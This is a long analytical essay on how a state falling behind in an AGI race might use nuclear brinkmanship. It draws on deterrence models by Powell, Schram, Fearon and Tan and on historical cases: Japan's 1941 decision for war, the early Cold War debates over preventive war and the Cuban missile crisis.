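Military strength plays almost no part in the standard brinkmanship model. A state that would lose every conventional battle can still raise the risk of nuclear war to make its rival back down, and how far it will go depends only on how much it cares about the dispute and how much it fears nuclear war. Powell thought this left out a choice that governments had faced in real crises. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he adds a trade-off between power and risk, in which using more force makes a state more likely to win the fighting but also makes escalation more likely.

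Suppose the leader wants an island worth 0.05 to it, and nuclear war is again worth −20. A small raid has a 50% chance of taking the island and a 0.05% chance of causing nuclear war. A full assault has a 90% chance of taking the island but a 0.5% chance of causing nuclear war. The raid is worth about 0.015 to the leader and the assault about −0.055, so the leader would either raid or do nothing.

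Powell's main result is that a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side. He also finds that when force raises the risk of nuclear escalation more sharply, large wars become less likely and small ones more likely, which formalizes the stability–instability paradox. The leader would therefore leave most of its superiority unused in a dispute over something the laggard plainly values more.

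AGI might weaken the trade-off. If precise drones and cyberattacks gave the leader a 90% chance of taking the island at the raid's low risk, the operation would be worth about 0.035, more than twice as much as the raid. *Threading the Needle* (2025) calls this kind of capability an effective limited conventional option, meaning one that can succeed while staying below the level of escalation the attacker wants to avoid. It is one of the paper's two conditions for coercing a nuclear-armed rival with conventional threats. A sub-nuclear advantage therefore matters most for small gains that the leader can take quickly and precisely.

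Schram goes further and argues that overwhelming force can itself reduce nuclear risk. A lopsided war ends sooner, which leaves less time for accidents. In his model the chance that a conventional war turns nuclear is

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

Here p is one side's chance of winning the conventional war, n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents at any moment, and α measures how quickly wars end by conventional means. If n is a tenth of α, a war between equals has a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear, while a war that one side has a 95% chance of winning has a 0.5% chance. Schram thinks this difference helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully, when earlier theory would have predicted restraint.

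The weaker state can raise the risk of nuclear war again by decentralising or automating its launch decisions, which increases Schram's n. Goldstein and Salib expect steps like these from a government that doubts its arsenal. If they made n five times larger, the lopsided war would have a 2.3% chance of turning nuclear, almost as high as in the war between equals. Schram's model also covers only disputes that neither side would deliberately fight a nuclear war over, so it cannot show what happens when the weaker side believes that its survival depends on the result.

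A laggard with other ways to fight may prefer them to nuclear risk. Schram and Kenkel (2024) compare two kinds of crisis. In one, states can only raise the risk of nuclear war, and the more determined state takes more risk and does better. In the other, states can also compete with limited military means, and a more determined state may choose less risky measures. A determined laggard might therefore start with sabotage or a blockade. But if the leader can defeat every such measure, the laggard can compete only by raising the risk of nuclear war.

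Partial missile defences could also make a leader accept more risk, because they might reduce the damage from retaliation even if they could not prevent it. If defences cut the leader's expected loss in a nuclear war from 20 to 10, the risk of war it would accept to avoid losing half of what is at stake rises from 2.4% to 4.5%. Powell studied the same effect for American defences against a small nuclear state. He found that unless the defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the chance of nuclear weapons hitting the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder. This would happen even if Washington judged the quality of its defences correctly.

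Growing rich may make the leader more cautious, since it has more to lose. If its prosperity made nuclear war four times as bad for it, while the island's value stayed the same, its critical risk over the island would fall from 0.24% to 0.06%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because GDP doesn't measure most of what a nuclear war destroys.

### Fearon's case that AGI leaves the auction in place

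Fearon applies this reasoning to AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). He argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effects of nuclear weapons. In particular, he does not expect AGI to make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state.

In Fearon's account, nuclear weapons transformed international politics because they let a state destroy its rival's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state's ability to defend itself depended on the size and quality of its forces, and so ultimately on its population and economy. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. In his view, its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even without a powerful ally. The United States has thousands more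 warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger wrestler can throw the other even if he cares less about winning. Between states with secure second strikes, he argues, an intense conflict is more like an auction. The outcome depends on which side will run the higher risk of nuclear escalation, or put up with limited nuclear damage. A state that has just lost a conventional battle can still bid, so the balance of interests becomes "at least as important as the conventional balance of ...".

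He concludes that a risk of nuclear war remains between nuclear-armed states, although one side is very unlikely to drive its tanks into the other's capital. The risk grows with how strongly both sides care about the dispute. His examples are Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan.

An AGI leader could escape the auction only with a reliable disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps going right, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender can use decoys or choose its moves randomly, and no intelligence can predict random moves without more information. If missile defences became excellent, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

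Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken a rival's existing arsenal and, like Goldstein and Salib, expects the rival to respond in ways that may themselves be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. He also accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent, depending on which side cared more about that territory.

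North Korea is a weaker example than it first appears. Its government survived for more than fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006, and, as Fearon notes, its conventional missiles can easily reach Seoul. Fearon's broader argument does not depend on this case, but it does require the laggard to believe that its deterrent will survive. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, which may be wrong.

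### Losses that never come up for auction

Fearon's argument is strongest where armies would have to cross borders. A state falling behind could lose a great deal without an invasion. Its companies might lose their foreign customers to cheaper AI-run competitors, and its neighbours might come to depend on the leader's technology and money. With losses like these, there would be no particular day on which it made sense to put missiles on alert.

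Brinkmanship also requires a demand that the other side can meet. The leader can withdraw from an island, but it cannot order other countries to buy the laggard's goods. It could halt its AGI programme, but it would then give up nearly everything it hoped to gain. If both sides value that programme equally, both have a critical risk of 4.8% in the example above, and neither can be sure which is more resolute. In Powell's model, crises occur under this uncertainty. So a laggard that tries to stop its slow decline with one large demand would be choosing a dangerous issue for brinkmanship.

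Fearon claims only that new weapons and higher productivity will not enable a state to take control of a nuclear-armed state's territory or government by force. North Korea shows the limit of that protection, since its arsenal helps keep the regime safe but has not made the country rich. A great power that lost an AGI race might end up in a similar position. Many governments would find this humiliating, but for most it would not be nearly enough reason to accept a 5% chance of nuclear war.

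Political subversion could bring a laggard closer to its existential threshold. Fearon expects AGI to make propaganda more effective, and he thinks it would mostly increase distrust and division. He considers it fanciful that AGI could make a large majority of people believe whatever its owner wanted. But division could still bring down a government that is safe from invasion. If rulers believed that the leader was behind the unrest, they might view a series of protests as they would an invasion. A nuclear threat would be a clumsy response, because they could not easily prove who was responsible, and stopping the propaganda might not stop the protests.

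### The "suicide region" in an AGI race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the race before either state has won it. The danger the two sides share is a misaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human welfare, rather than nuclear war. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the slower state gets a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. The payoffs are

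First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each state prefers to be first whenever the top line is larger. The term containing D is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. The states race whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.5, D is 100, and the slower state gets nothing. The states race once V passes 2, but deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only if V is above 102. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region. If D rises to 1,000, the region still begins at 2 but extends to 1,002, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

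Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In the AGI race, he argues, waiting is not safe, because the winner dominates the loser in every domain and faces no credible second strike. In a shorter version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan calls the winner's lead fatal for the loser and concludes that the logic of mutually assured destruction no longer applies.

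That premise holds only if AGI can disarm the loser. If Fearon is right and the arsenal survives, the loser keeps its territory and government, and the winner's prize is smaller. The model can represent this by raising S, the loser's share. If S is 0.4, the race starts when V passes 10 instead of 2, and the suicide region runs from 10 to 170. The region does not disappear until the two shares are nearly equal. A surviving arsenal therefore gives both states less reason to rush, though each still has some. Tan's remedies include an agreement to share the prize, which would also raise S.

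Adding nuclear danger to Tan's model would not by itself slow the race. If the loser responded to deployment by raising the risk of nuclear war, both states would share that risk, so it would cancel just as D does. A threat that could stop the rival from deploying would change this result, because waiting would then be safe again. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and will not stop, but he cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states can still choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

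Tan's two claims about the loser are also in tension. If losing is fatal, conceding is about as bad for the loser as nuclear war, so the loser's critical risk is close to 100%. Its threats against the winner would then be highly credible as long as its arsenal worked. The winner would be safe only after disarming the loser, and until then the loser would have a stronger reason to gamble than at any earlier stage of the race.

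## Japan's decision for war in 1941

Unlike the governments in these models, real governments have to guess their odds, and historians have an unusually full record of how Japan's did so in 1941. That December, Japan attacked the United States, whose industry was about ten times as large as its own. Japan's leaders had told one another for months that they had no way to make the Americans surrender. They went to war largely because they expected to grow weaker every month they waited.

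### From the war in China to the oil embargo

Japan invaded China in 1937 and could not finish the war. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) puts the army's losses there by late 1941 at 180,000 dead and 425,000 wounded. The fighting also consumed oil and metals that Japan bought largely from the United States, which supported Chiang Kai-shek's government in China.

Washington began cutting off these supplies in 1940. It stopped sales of aviation fuel in July, scrap iron in September, and iron ore, steel and copper over the winter. In September 1940 Japan joined Germany and Italy in the Tripartite Pact, hoping to deter the United States. Instead, the pact led many American officials to see Japan's expansion as part of Hitler's.

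Even so, Japan's government was not set on war in early 1941. In April the prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, called ministers and military chiefs together to discuss a draft agreement with the United States. In *Memoirs of Prince Konoye*, he recalls that the high command admitted it lacked the confidence and preparation to advance into Southeast Asia, and that those present favoured accepting the draft. His foreign minister then delayed the reply.

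In June, talks with the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) over oil supplies broke down, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which reduced the danger to Japan from the north. On 2 July an Imperial Conference decided to send troops into southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. Imperial Conferences met in the emperor's presence and approved what ministers and military chiefs had already agreed at "liaison conferences". The decision, *Japanese Imperial Policy*, provided for war preparations against Britain and the United States if diplomacy failed.

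President Roosevelt proposed that all the powers treat Indochina as neutral, got no useful answer, and on 26 July froze Japan's assets in the United States, so that Japan needed a licence to spend its dollars. *How Roosevelt Attacked Japan at Pearl Harbor* (Butow, 1996), which rebuts the claim in its title, describes Roosevelt as trying to keep the peace in the Pacific so that he could use his navy in the Atlantic. He meant to let some oil through and, in his words, tighten the noose "now and then". He had said for months that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the Dutch oilfields.

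The officials who issued the licences, led by Dean Acheson at the State Department, instead refused every Japanese request, so the freeze became a total embargo. When Roosevelt learned of this in August, he let it stand, for reasons that remain unclear. Britain and the Dutch joined the embargo, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a Japanese account that the US Army translated, says the reaction to the Indochina move completely surprised both the government and the high command.

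### The numbers on the table

Japan imported about 90% of its oil, and 75–80% of those imports came from the United States. Record estimates that its reserves would have lasted 18 to 24 months under normal use, and much less in a major campaign.

Japan's leaders heard several bad forecasts. At the end of July, Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the Planning Board that ran the war economy, reported that he expected the blockade to cause Japan to collapse within two years, according to Morton's US Army history, *Japan's Decision for War*. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. By September the outlook was worse. In *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, Suzuki said that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians.

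Japan also expected to fall further behind the United States militarily. Its strategists estimated that American war potential was seven to eight times their own, according to Russett's *No Clear and Present Danger* (1972). In late 1941 the Japanese navy had about 70% of the US navy's tonnage, but Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the US fleet by 70%. Japanese planners expected the tonnage ratio to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

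At the end of October, Suzuki presented a forecast of Japan's oil supply if it went to war in December and captured the Dutch fields. Japan would start with 8.4 million tons at home. The consumption column below is calculated from his other figures, and all quantities are in millions of tons.

| Year of the war | Oil from captured fields | Implied consumption | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
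| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

Even on this favourable forecast, Japan would end the second year of the war with about eleven days' supply. If Japan waited until March to attack, Suzuki expected demand to exceed supply by the middle of the second year.

The forecast also depended on tankers reaching Japan. The Planning Board assumed that Japan would lose 800,000 to 1,000,000 tons of shipping a year and could build about 600,000 tons. Actual losses kept growing, and by the end of the second year they exceeded construction.

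### From the September deadline to the attack

The Imperial Conference of 6 September decided that if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", in the translation of the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. According to Morton, General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, took this wording as a decision for war, but Konoye apparently did not.

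In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano presented the military view that Japan had no means of conquering the United States or breaking its will to fight. He said that even a great naval victory would not end the war, because the Americans would fall back on their industry. But he expected American forces to be so strong by the second half of 1942 that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them. He urged the government to avoid war if possible, and to start soon if not.

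According to Record, he was starker at an Imperial Conference that month, saying that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted and "would rather go down fighting than ignobly surrender without a struggle". The prepared text of his statement contains nothing like this.

On 24 September the two chiefs of staff asked for a final decision by 15 October. They wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north. On 12 October Konoye invited four ministers to his house to argue for more time. According to JACAR, the foreign minister still saw room for an agreement. Tojo would not withdraw troops from China, which any agreement required, and the navy minister would not commit himself. Two days later Konoye told Tojo that Japan ought to "give in for a time" to escape war. Tojo refused again, and Konoye resigned.

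Tojo succeeded him on 18 October, with an instruction from the emperor to reconsider the whole question without regard to the September decision. The new government discussed eleven questions in a week of liaison conferences. *Conclusions Reached After Study* recorded that Japan could not force the United States to submit by decisive military action, and that Germany and Italy could offer little help. Waiting until March would improve Japan's diplomatic position, but the high command said the delay would make an offensive "absolutely impossible", since the Americans and their partners were adding some 4,000 soldiers a month in the Philippines and Malaya. The conferences therefore recommended starting the war by early December.

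On 5 November an Imperial Conference approved this timetable and two last offers to the United States. Under the first, Japan would leave most of China within two years of a peace settlement but keep garrisons in the north and on the island of Hainan. Under the second, a truce, Japan would advance no further in Southeast Asia, and the United States would sell it oil and stop obstructing its efforts to settle the war in China. Suzuki said that if Japan did not fight, it would be too weak to resist by the following autumn and would have to yield. Tojo feared that Japan would "become a third-class nation after 2 or 3 years" if it sat still.

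The reply from US Secretary of State Cordell Hull arrived on 27 November and called for Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo recalled that everyone was "dumbfounded". Butow points out that Hull's note was marked tentative, set no date for withdrawal and did not mention Manchuria, which Japan had held since 1931. The Japanese government did not explore these ambiguities. When the president of the Privy Council asked on 1 December whether "China" included Manchuria, the foreign minister replied that he was not sure but believed it did.

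By then the carriers were on their way to Hawaii, with orders to turn back if diplomacy succeeded. The conference of 1 December voted unanimously for war, and the emperor did not speak. The Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, Hawaiian time.

### The settlement they hoped for

Japan planned to seize Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies within about five months, fortify a ring of Pacific islands, and defend the ring until the Americans tired of attacking it. The raid on Pearl Harbor was meant to keep the US Pacific Fleet from interfering long enough for Japan to do this. Japan did not plan to defeat the United States, but Morton says it hoped to keep a substantial part of its gains in the eventual peace.

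On 13 November a liaison conference approved a plan for ending the war that relied mainly on what other countries would do. The planners expected Germany and Italy to help defeat Britain, and the Americans, left alone, to lose heart. Propaganda would persuade the Americans that fighting Japan was pointless. Japan would look for a chance to make peace after its southern conquests, Chiang's surrender or some German success, and might offer the Americans tin, rubber and an arrangement over the Philippines.

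On 29 November, Tojo told a meeting of former prime ministers that the government had considered Soviet or Vatican mediation to end a war but had no definite plan it trusted, and he asked them for suggestions. This account comes from Tojo's testimony at his trial, where he had good reason to make the planning look careful, so the admission is probably true.

Some of the former prime ministers were unconvinced. Two, both admirals, thought Japan should refrain from war even if the talks failed. Konoye asked why Japan could not carry on without war, even with economic relations broken, and Tojo answered that this would end in "gradual impoverishment". The government's case depended on equating a fight for Japan's sphere of influence in Asia with a fight for its existence. Another view at the meeting was that Japan should fight for its existence even if it foresaw defeat, but that fighting merely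 for its sphere of influence would be dangerous.

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, never believed in a negotiated end to the war. He had warned Konoye in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence beyond that. To win, he wrote, Japan would have to march into Washington and sign the treaty in the White House.

Many other officers expected less of the Americans. One senior staff officer thought a nation of immigrants would lack unity and lose the will to fight after one severe blow. Japan's 1904 war with Russia encouraged such hopes. Eri Hotta, a historian of the decision, notes in the Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013) that Japan had entered that war without an exit plan too, and that President Theodore Roosevelt had stepped in to arrange the peace.

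Japan could have attacked only the British and Dutch and left American territory alone. Morton thinks the decision to attack the United States was perhaps Japan's major error, because without it Roosevelt would have had to ask a divided Congress for war over other countries' colonies. The October study had concluded that Japan could not limit the war in this way, because the United States was too close to Britain and both had too great an interest in the Dutch colonies. An advance on the Dutch East Indies alone would also be open to attack from Singapore, Hong Kong and the Philippines, according to the study. Tokyo was probably right about the American government's intentions, since Russett reports that Roosevelt privately promised Britain armed support in the first days of December, but nobody can know how Congress would have voted.

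### Why American officials did not expect it

Before Pearl Harbor, Acheson held that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, also thought the Japanese would have the sense to avoid war with the United States. Both were right that such a war would end in disaster for Japan, but they were comparing it with the peace Japan had enjoyed before the embargo. By the autumn, Japan's leaders expected to run out of oil if they did not fight.

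The error was avoidable. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, cabled in early November that Japan might risk "national hara kiri" to make itself immune to embargoes, and Roosevelt had predicted Japan's move on the Dutch oilfields more than a year earlier. But hardliners at the State Department regarded Japan as a paper tiger that would back down under pressure. Record cites the historian David Kahn, who argues that racism and a belief in Japanese rationality together kept Americans from expecting an attack.

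A leader in an AGI race could easily repeat Acheson's reasoning and conclude that its rival would not fight because the rival could not win. That conclusion is safe only if the rival also has a tolerable future without fighting.

### Rational choice, pride, politics and loss

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1988 that the decision was rational. In the passages that Record quotes, Sagan uses "rational" to mean that Japan's leaders consciously sought the best outcome according to a consistent set of values. He describes "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Russett reaches a similar view, stressing that a group made the decision in stages over several months and kept reopening it. The case also fits Copeland's later argument about states that fear losing vital trade.

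Much in the records supports this. Japan's planners did forecast that time was against them, and their naval ratios were accurate. But nearly all their careful work concerned material strength. They could say how many tons of oil they would have in 1943, yet as Russett notes, they never analysed how Pearl Harbor would affect the American will to win, on which the whole plan depended.

Record puts more weight on pride. He concludes that Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction together determined the decision, and that accepting the American terms would have meant giving up the empire and any claim to be a great power. He also argues that the Japanese confused honour with interest and that the two governments misjudged each other. This conflicts with Sagan less than it seems to, because a government can reason well from disastrous priorities. Sagan takes the leaders' values as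 given and asks whether they acted on them sensibly, while Record asks why they valued an empire in China above their country's safety.

Scholars disagree about whether Japan could have retreated. Butow insists that the Japanese chose force freely and wanted the United States to capitulate diplomatically. Russett calls the situation a Hobson's choice, meaning a choice with only one real option, and much of his case rests on politics inside Japan. The army had built its prestige on the war in China, and Tojo feared that concessions would set off a revolt by extremist officers. In the 1930s extremists had plotted several coups and murdered politicians they thought too conciliatory. Leaders who saved the country by withdrawing might therefore have lost their positions or their lives. Like the faction in Powell's model that would rather fight than lose office, they judged peace by how it would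 affect them personally.

Hotta also blames the leaders, but more for failing to speak plainly than for fearing a coup. She told the Carnegie Council that ministers and military chiefs met more than 70 times in the year before the war, so civilians could not claim that the military had duped them. Commanders put up a bold front to save face and satisfy their younger officers. Civilians accepted each step toward war because they told themselves that a diplomatic breakthrough would cancel it.

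The navy's conduct is the best evidence for Hotta's account. The army left it to the navy to judge the prospects of a war against the United States, and saw no reason to object unless the navy said outright that it would lose. The navy did not say so, and its minister avoided the question at Konoye's house in October. As late as 30 November, the emperor's brother told him that the navy wanted to avoid war. The emperor asked Tojo about it, and the next day's conference went ahead. After the war, the emperor said he had feared a coup if he vetoed the decision. Hotta thinks this also shows that he believed he could have vetoed it.

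The economist Makino Kuniaki has argued that Japan's leaders chose war because people who face a sure loss will gamble to avoid it, even at poor odds, a pattern described by prospect theory. Japan's leaders did talk this way. After the war, an imperial prince recalled that Japan had entered it believing the country was "doomed to collapse even without war" and so would have nothing to regret if it lost.

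But leaders who judged risk coolly would also have chosen war if they believed decline was as bad as defeat. Suppose they value a favourable settlement at 1 and a lost war at 0. If they value decline without war at 0.3, war makes sense only if the chance of getting the settlement is above 30%. If they value decline at 0, the same as defeat, any chance is enough. We therefore cannot tell from the records whether the prospect of loss distorted the Japanese leaders' judgement of risk. It is clear from them that the leaders had come to treat impoverishment and defeat as nearly the same outcome, which explains most of the decision.

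Going to war was the worst mistake Japan's leaders made. If Japan had left China, it would have been poorer but kept its cities, government and navy. Instead, it lost the empire it was trying to save, and the war ended after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japanese cities.

### How closely an AGI race would resemble 1941

Japan had been falling behind the United States in ships and factories since at least 1940, when Congress voted for a larger fleet, and the 1941 embargo then cut its oil supply. In April 1941, nine months after the fleet vote, Japan's high command still had no confidence in a southern advance and favoured a deal. Japan's leaders set fixed deadlines for war only after the embargo. One case cannot cleanly separate the two causes, but the loss of oil seems to explain why the leaders wanted war, and the widening gap in ships and factories why they wanted it soon.

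A state that falls behind in AGI would mostly face relative decline. Its economy and army would do at least as much as they did the year before, but the leader's would do far more. Export controls on AI chips are the obvious modern counterpart to the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, but they work more slowly, because a data centre can keep running the chips it already has, while a fleet without oil stops. China also makes its own chips, though far fewer than the United States can buy. The controls widen the gap by slowing a rival's growth, but they don't set a date by which its forces stop working.

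Chip controls could still have a political effect like that of the oil embargo. Japan's leaders saw the American, British, Chinese and Dutch measures as a joint plan to encircle them, and a state falling behind in AGI might see chip controls in a similar way. The closest match to Japan's shrinking oil reserves would be a date on which that state expected to lose its secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

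Japan could also hope to end its oil shortage by conquest. The oil it needed was a few weeks' sailing away, in colonies their owners could barely defend, and Suzuki told the September conference that supplies might start to arrive after about six months. A state behind in the AGI race could not take the lead by occupying territory, with the possible exception of Taiwan and its chip plants.

A state falling behind in AGI, on the other hand, might be able to attack the source of its rival's power, which Japan could not do. Japan could damage the existing American fleet, but it could not reach the factories and shipyards that then replaced the fleet many times over. A laggard with missiles and cyber weapons could attack the leader's data centres directly. Whether that would help depends on how quickly the leader could rebuild, but the temptation to attack would be greater than Japan's was in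 1941.

To get its oil back, Japan would have had to abandon its conquest in China, for which 180,000 soldiers had died. The president of the Privy Council told the last conference that one more concession would wipe out gains going back to 1894. A laggard that is not fighting a war of conquest would have to concede much less, but it might also have less to bargain with. The Americans said Japan could end the embargo by withdrawing its troops, but no withdrawal by a laggard would close a gap in AGI. The leader would have to offer the laggard something in return for its restraint, such as access to its AI systems.

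Nuclear weapons are the biggest difference between Japan's situation in 1941 and that of a nuclear-armed state falling behind an AGI leader. Japan's leaders expected air raids. At the conference of 1 December, the Privy Council president asked how the government would house people after a widespread fire, and was told that it would evacuate some and put up simple buildings for the rest. No such plan would be adequate after a nuclear attack. The example above valued a lost war at 0. If losing instead meant a nuclear war worth −20, the value used earlier for brinkmanship, even leaders who valued decline at 0 would need a better than 95% chance of success before they preferred to fight.

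A nuclear arsenal also weakens the argument that persuaded the Japanese cabinet. Suzuki argued that Japan would soon be unable to defend itself and would have to accept whatever terms the Americans set. Missiles already in their silos do not depend on imported fuel or on the size of next year's fleet, so a lagging state that trusts its missiles to survive an attack can wait without becoming defenseless.

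Neither point rules out a limited attack by a laggard that expects the fighting to stay limited. Japan's leaders expected that too, and they had reasons to think the Americans would settle rather than fight a long war. The attack on Pearl Harbor destroyed whatever chance there was of a settlement. A laggard that struck a few data centres would be making the same kind of guess about how an angry and much stronger country would respond.

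## Nuclear-armed states that fell behind

Japan's leaders in 1941 had no way to destroy American cities. Since 1945, several nuclear-armed governments have been weaker than a rival, or expected to become so. None of them started a nuclear war, though the Soviet Union came close in 1962. The earliest was the United States, which was well ahead but expected to lose much of its advantage within a few years.

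### An American lead that was about to shrink

The United States was the only nuclear power until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American planners then expected that by about 1954 the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. Under Copeland's theory, this situation is the most dangerous.

Some Americans wanted to attack first. The historian Gentile says the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced postwar planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended a strong American ideal. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A week later, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could wipe out Russia's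 atomic bases in a week.

The military case for attacking the Soviet Union was weak. In May 1949, according to Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. NSC-68, the strategy paper that Paul Nitze's team at the State Department finished in April 1950, agreed. It warned that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn, but he recommended a large military build-up. After the Korean War began that June, American defence spending roughly tripled.

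Hydrogen bombs reopened the question of preventive war under Eisenhower, who had wondered in 1953 whether the United States might have to choose the moment for war. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. At the end of that year Eisenhower approved a policy that rejected preventive war and any act intended to provoke war.

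Fear of nuclear retaliation explains only part of this restraint, since for most of those years the Soviet Union could have hit few American cities. The Americans could also tolerate waiting because, although they were becoming vulnerable to attack, they still had a much larger economy and many more bombs, and expected to keep both advantages. A state falling behind in AGI would have no such advantages to rely on.

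### The missile balance in 1962

By 1962 the Soviet Union had the bomb but was far behind in the means of delivering it. After the Sputnik launches of 1957, many Americans believed that the Soviets led in missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used that belief to put pressure on the West. His bluff collapsed in 1961, when an intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place and a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, made the American lead public in a speech that autumn (The American Prospect, 1994).

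Norris's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) counts the forces available to each side in October and November 1962. The figures for weapons ready to use come from Kristensen and Norris's *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | up to 182 | about 42 |
| Warheads on submarines assigned to strike the other side's homeland | 112 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons ready to use | about 3,500 | 300–500 |
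| Total stockpile | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |

The Soviet missiles were also worse. Morgan (2023) explains in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that crews needed several hours to fuel them and could keep them fuelled for only a couple of days, because the fuel corroded the tanks. Khrushchev's advisers told him it would take years to match the Americans.

Khrushchev did not want to wait. The Soviet Union had more than 500 shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe but not the United States. Moving some of them to Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads that could hit American territory. In May 1962 he proposed doing this in secret.

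According to HistoryNet, Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, objected at once that the Americans would find the launchers because Cuba had too few palm trees to hide them. The Presidium, the party's ruling body, took two meetings and four days to approve the plan, according to a note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. In July Soviet officers flew over the sites and found that Mikoyan was right, since the palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. *Blundering on the brink* reports that this news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

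### Why Khrushchev took the risk

Morgan reviews historians' five main explanations for the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba. Khrushchev may have wanted to correct the missile imbalance, protect Cuba from an American invasion, restore his prestige with a success, answer the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, or gain something to trade for West Berlin. Few historians still defend the Berlin explanation, since Khrushchev never raised the city during the crisis. Morgan considers the missile balance and the defence of Cuba the most important motives, and doubts that any one motive would have been enough.

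Radchenko and Zubok, who used newly released Soviet documents, put less weight on calculation and more on Khrushchev's resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and his fear that Kennedy would overthrow Fidel Castro and humiliate Moscow. Khrushchev's own account supports the Cuban explanation. On 30 October he told Czechoslovak leaders that the missiles had been meant to save Cuba and were of little military importance to the Soviet Union, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). But he had just agreed to remove the missiles and had good reason to call that a victory. He also told the Czechoslovak leaders that he had dropped his demand about Turkey, without mentioning that Kennedy had secretly promised to withdraw the Jupiters.

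Both leading explanations for why the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba involve military weakness. The Soviet Union had too few missiles that could reach the United States, and it could not defend Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, with conventional forces. Putting missiles on the island was a cheap way to address both problems.

The missiles in Cuba appealed to Khrushchev partly because he misjudged the danger. He expected to finish deploying them before the Americans noticed, and then expected Kennedy to tolerate them as he himself tolerated the American missiles in Turkey. He therefore planned a fait accompli, not the kind of contest in risk-taking that Schelling and Powell describe. That contest began in October, when an American spy plane photographed the sites.

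### "Between one out of three and even"

Kennedy later put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, quoted in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022). Among others in the room, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in a hundred, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman estimates that such a crisis has a greater than 10% chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war.

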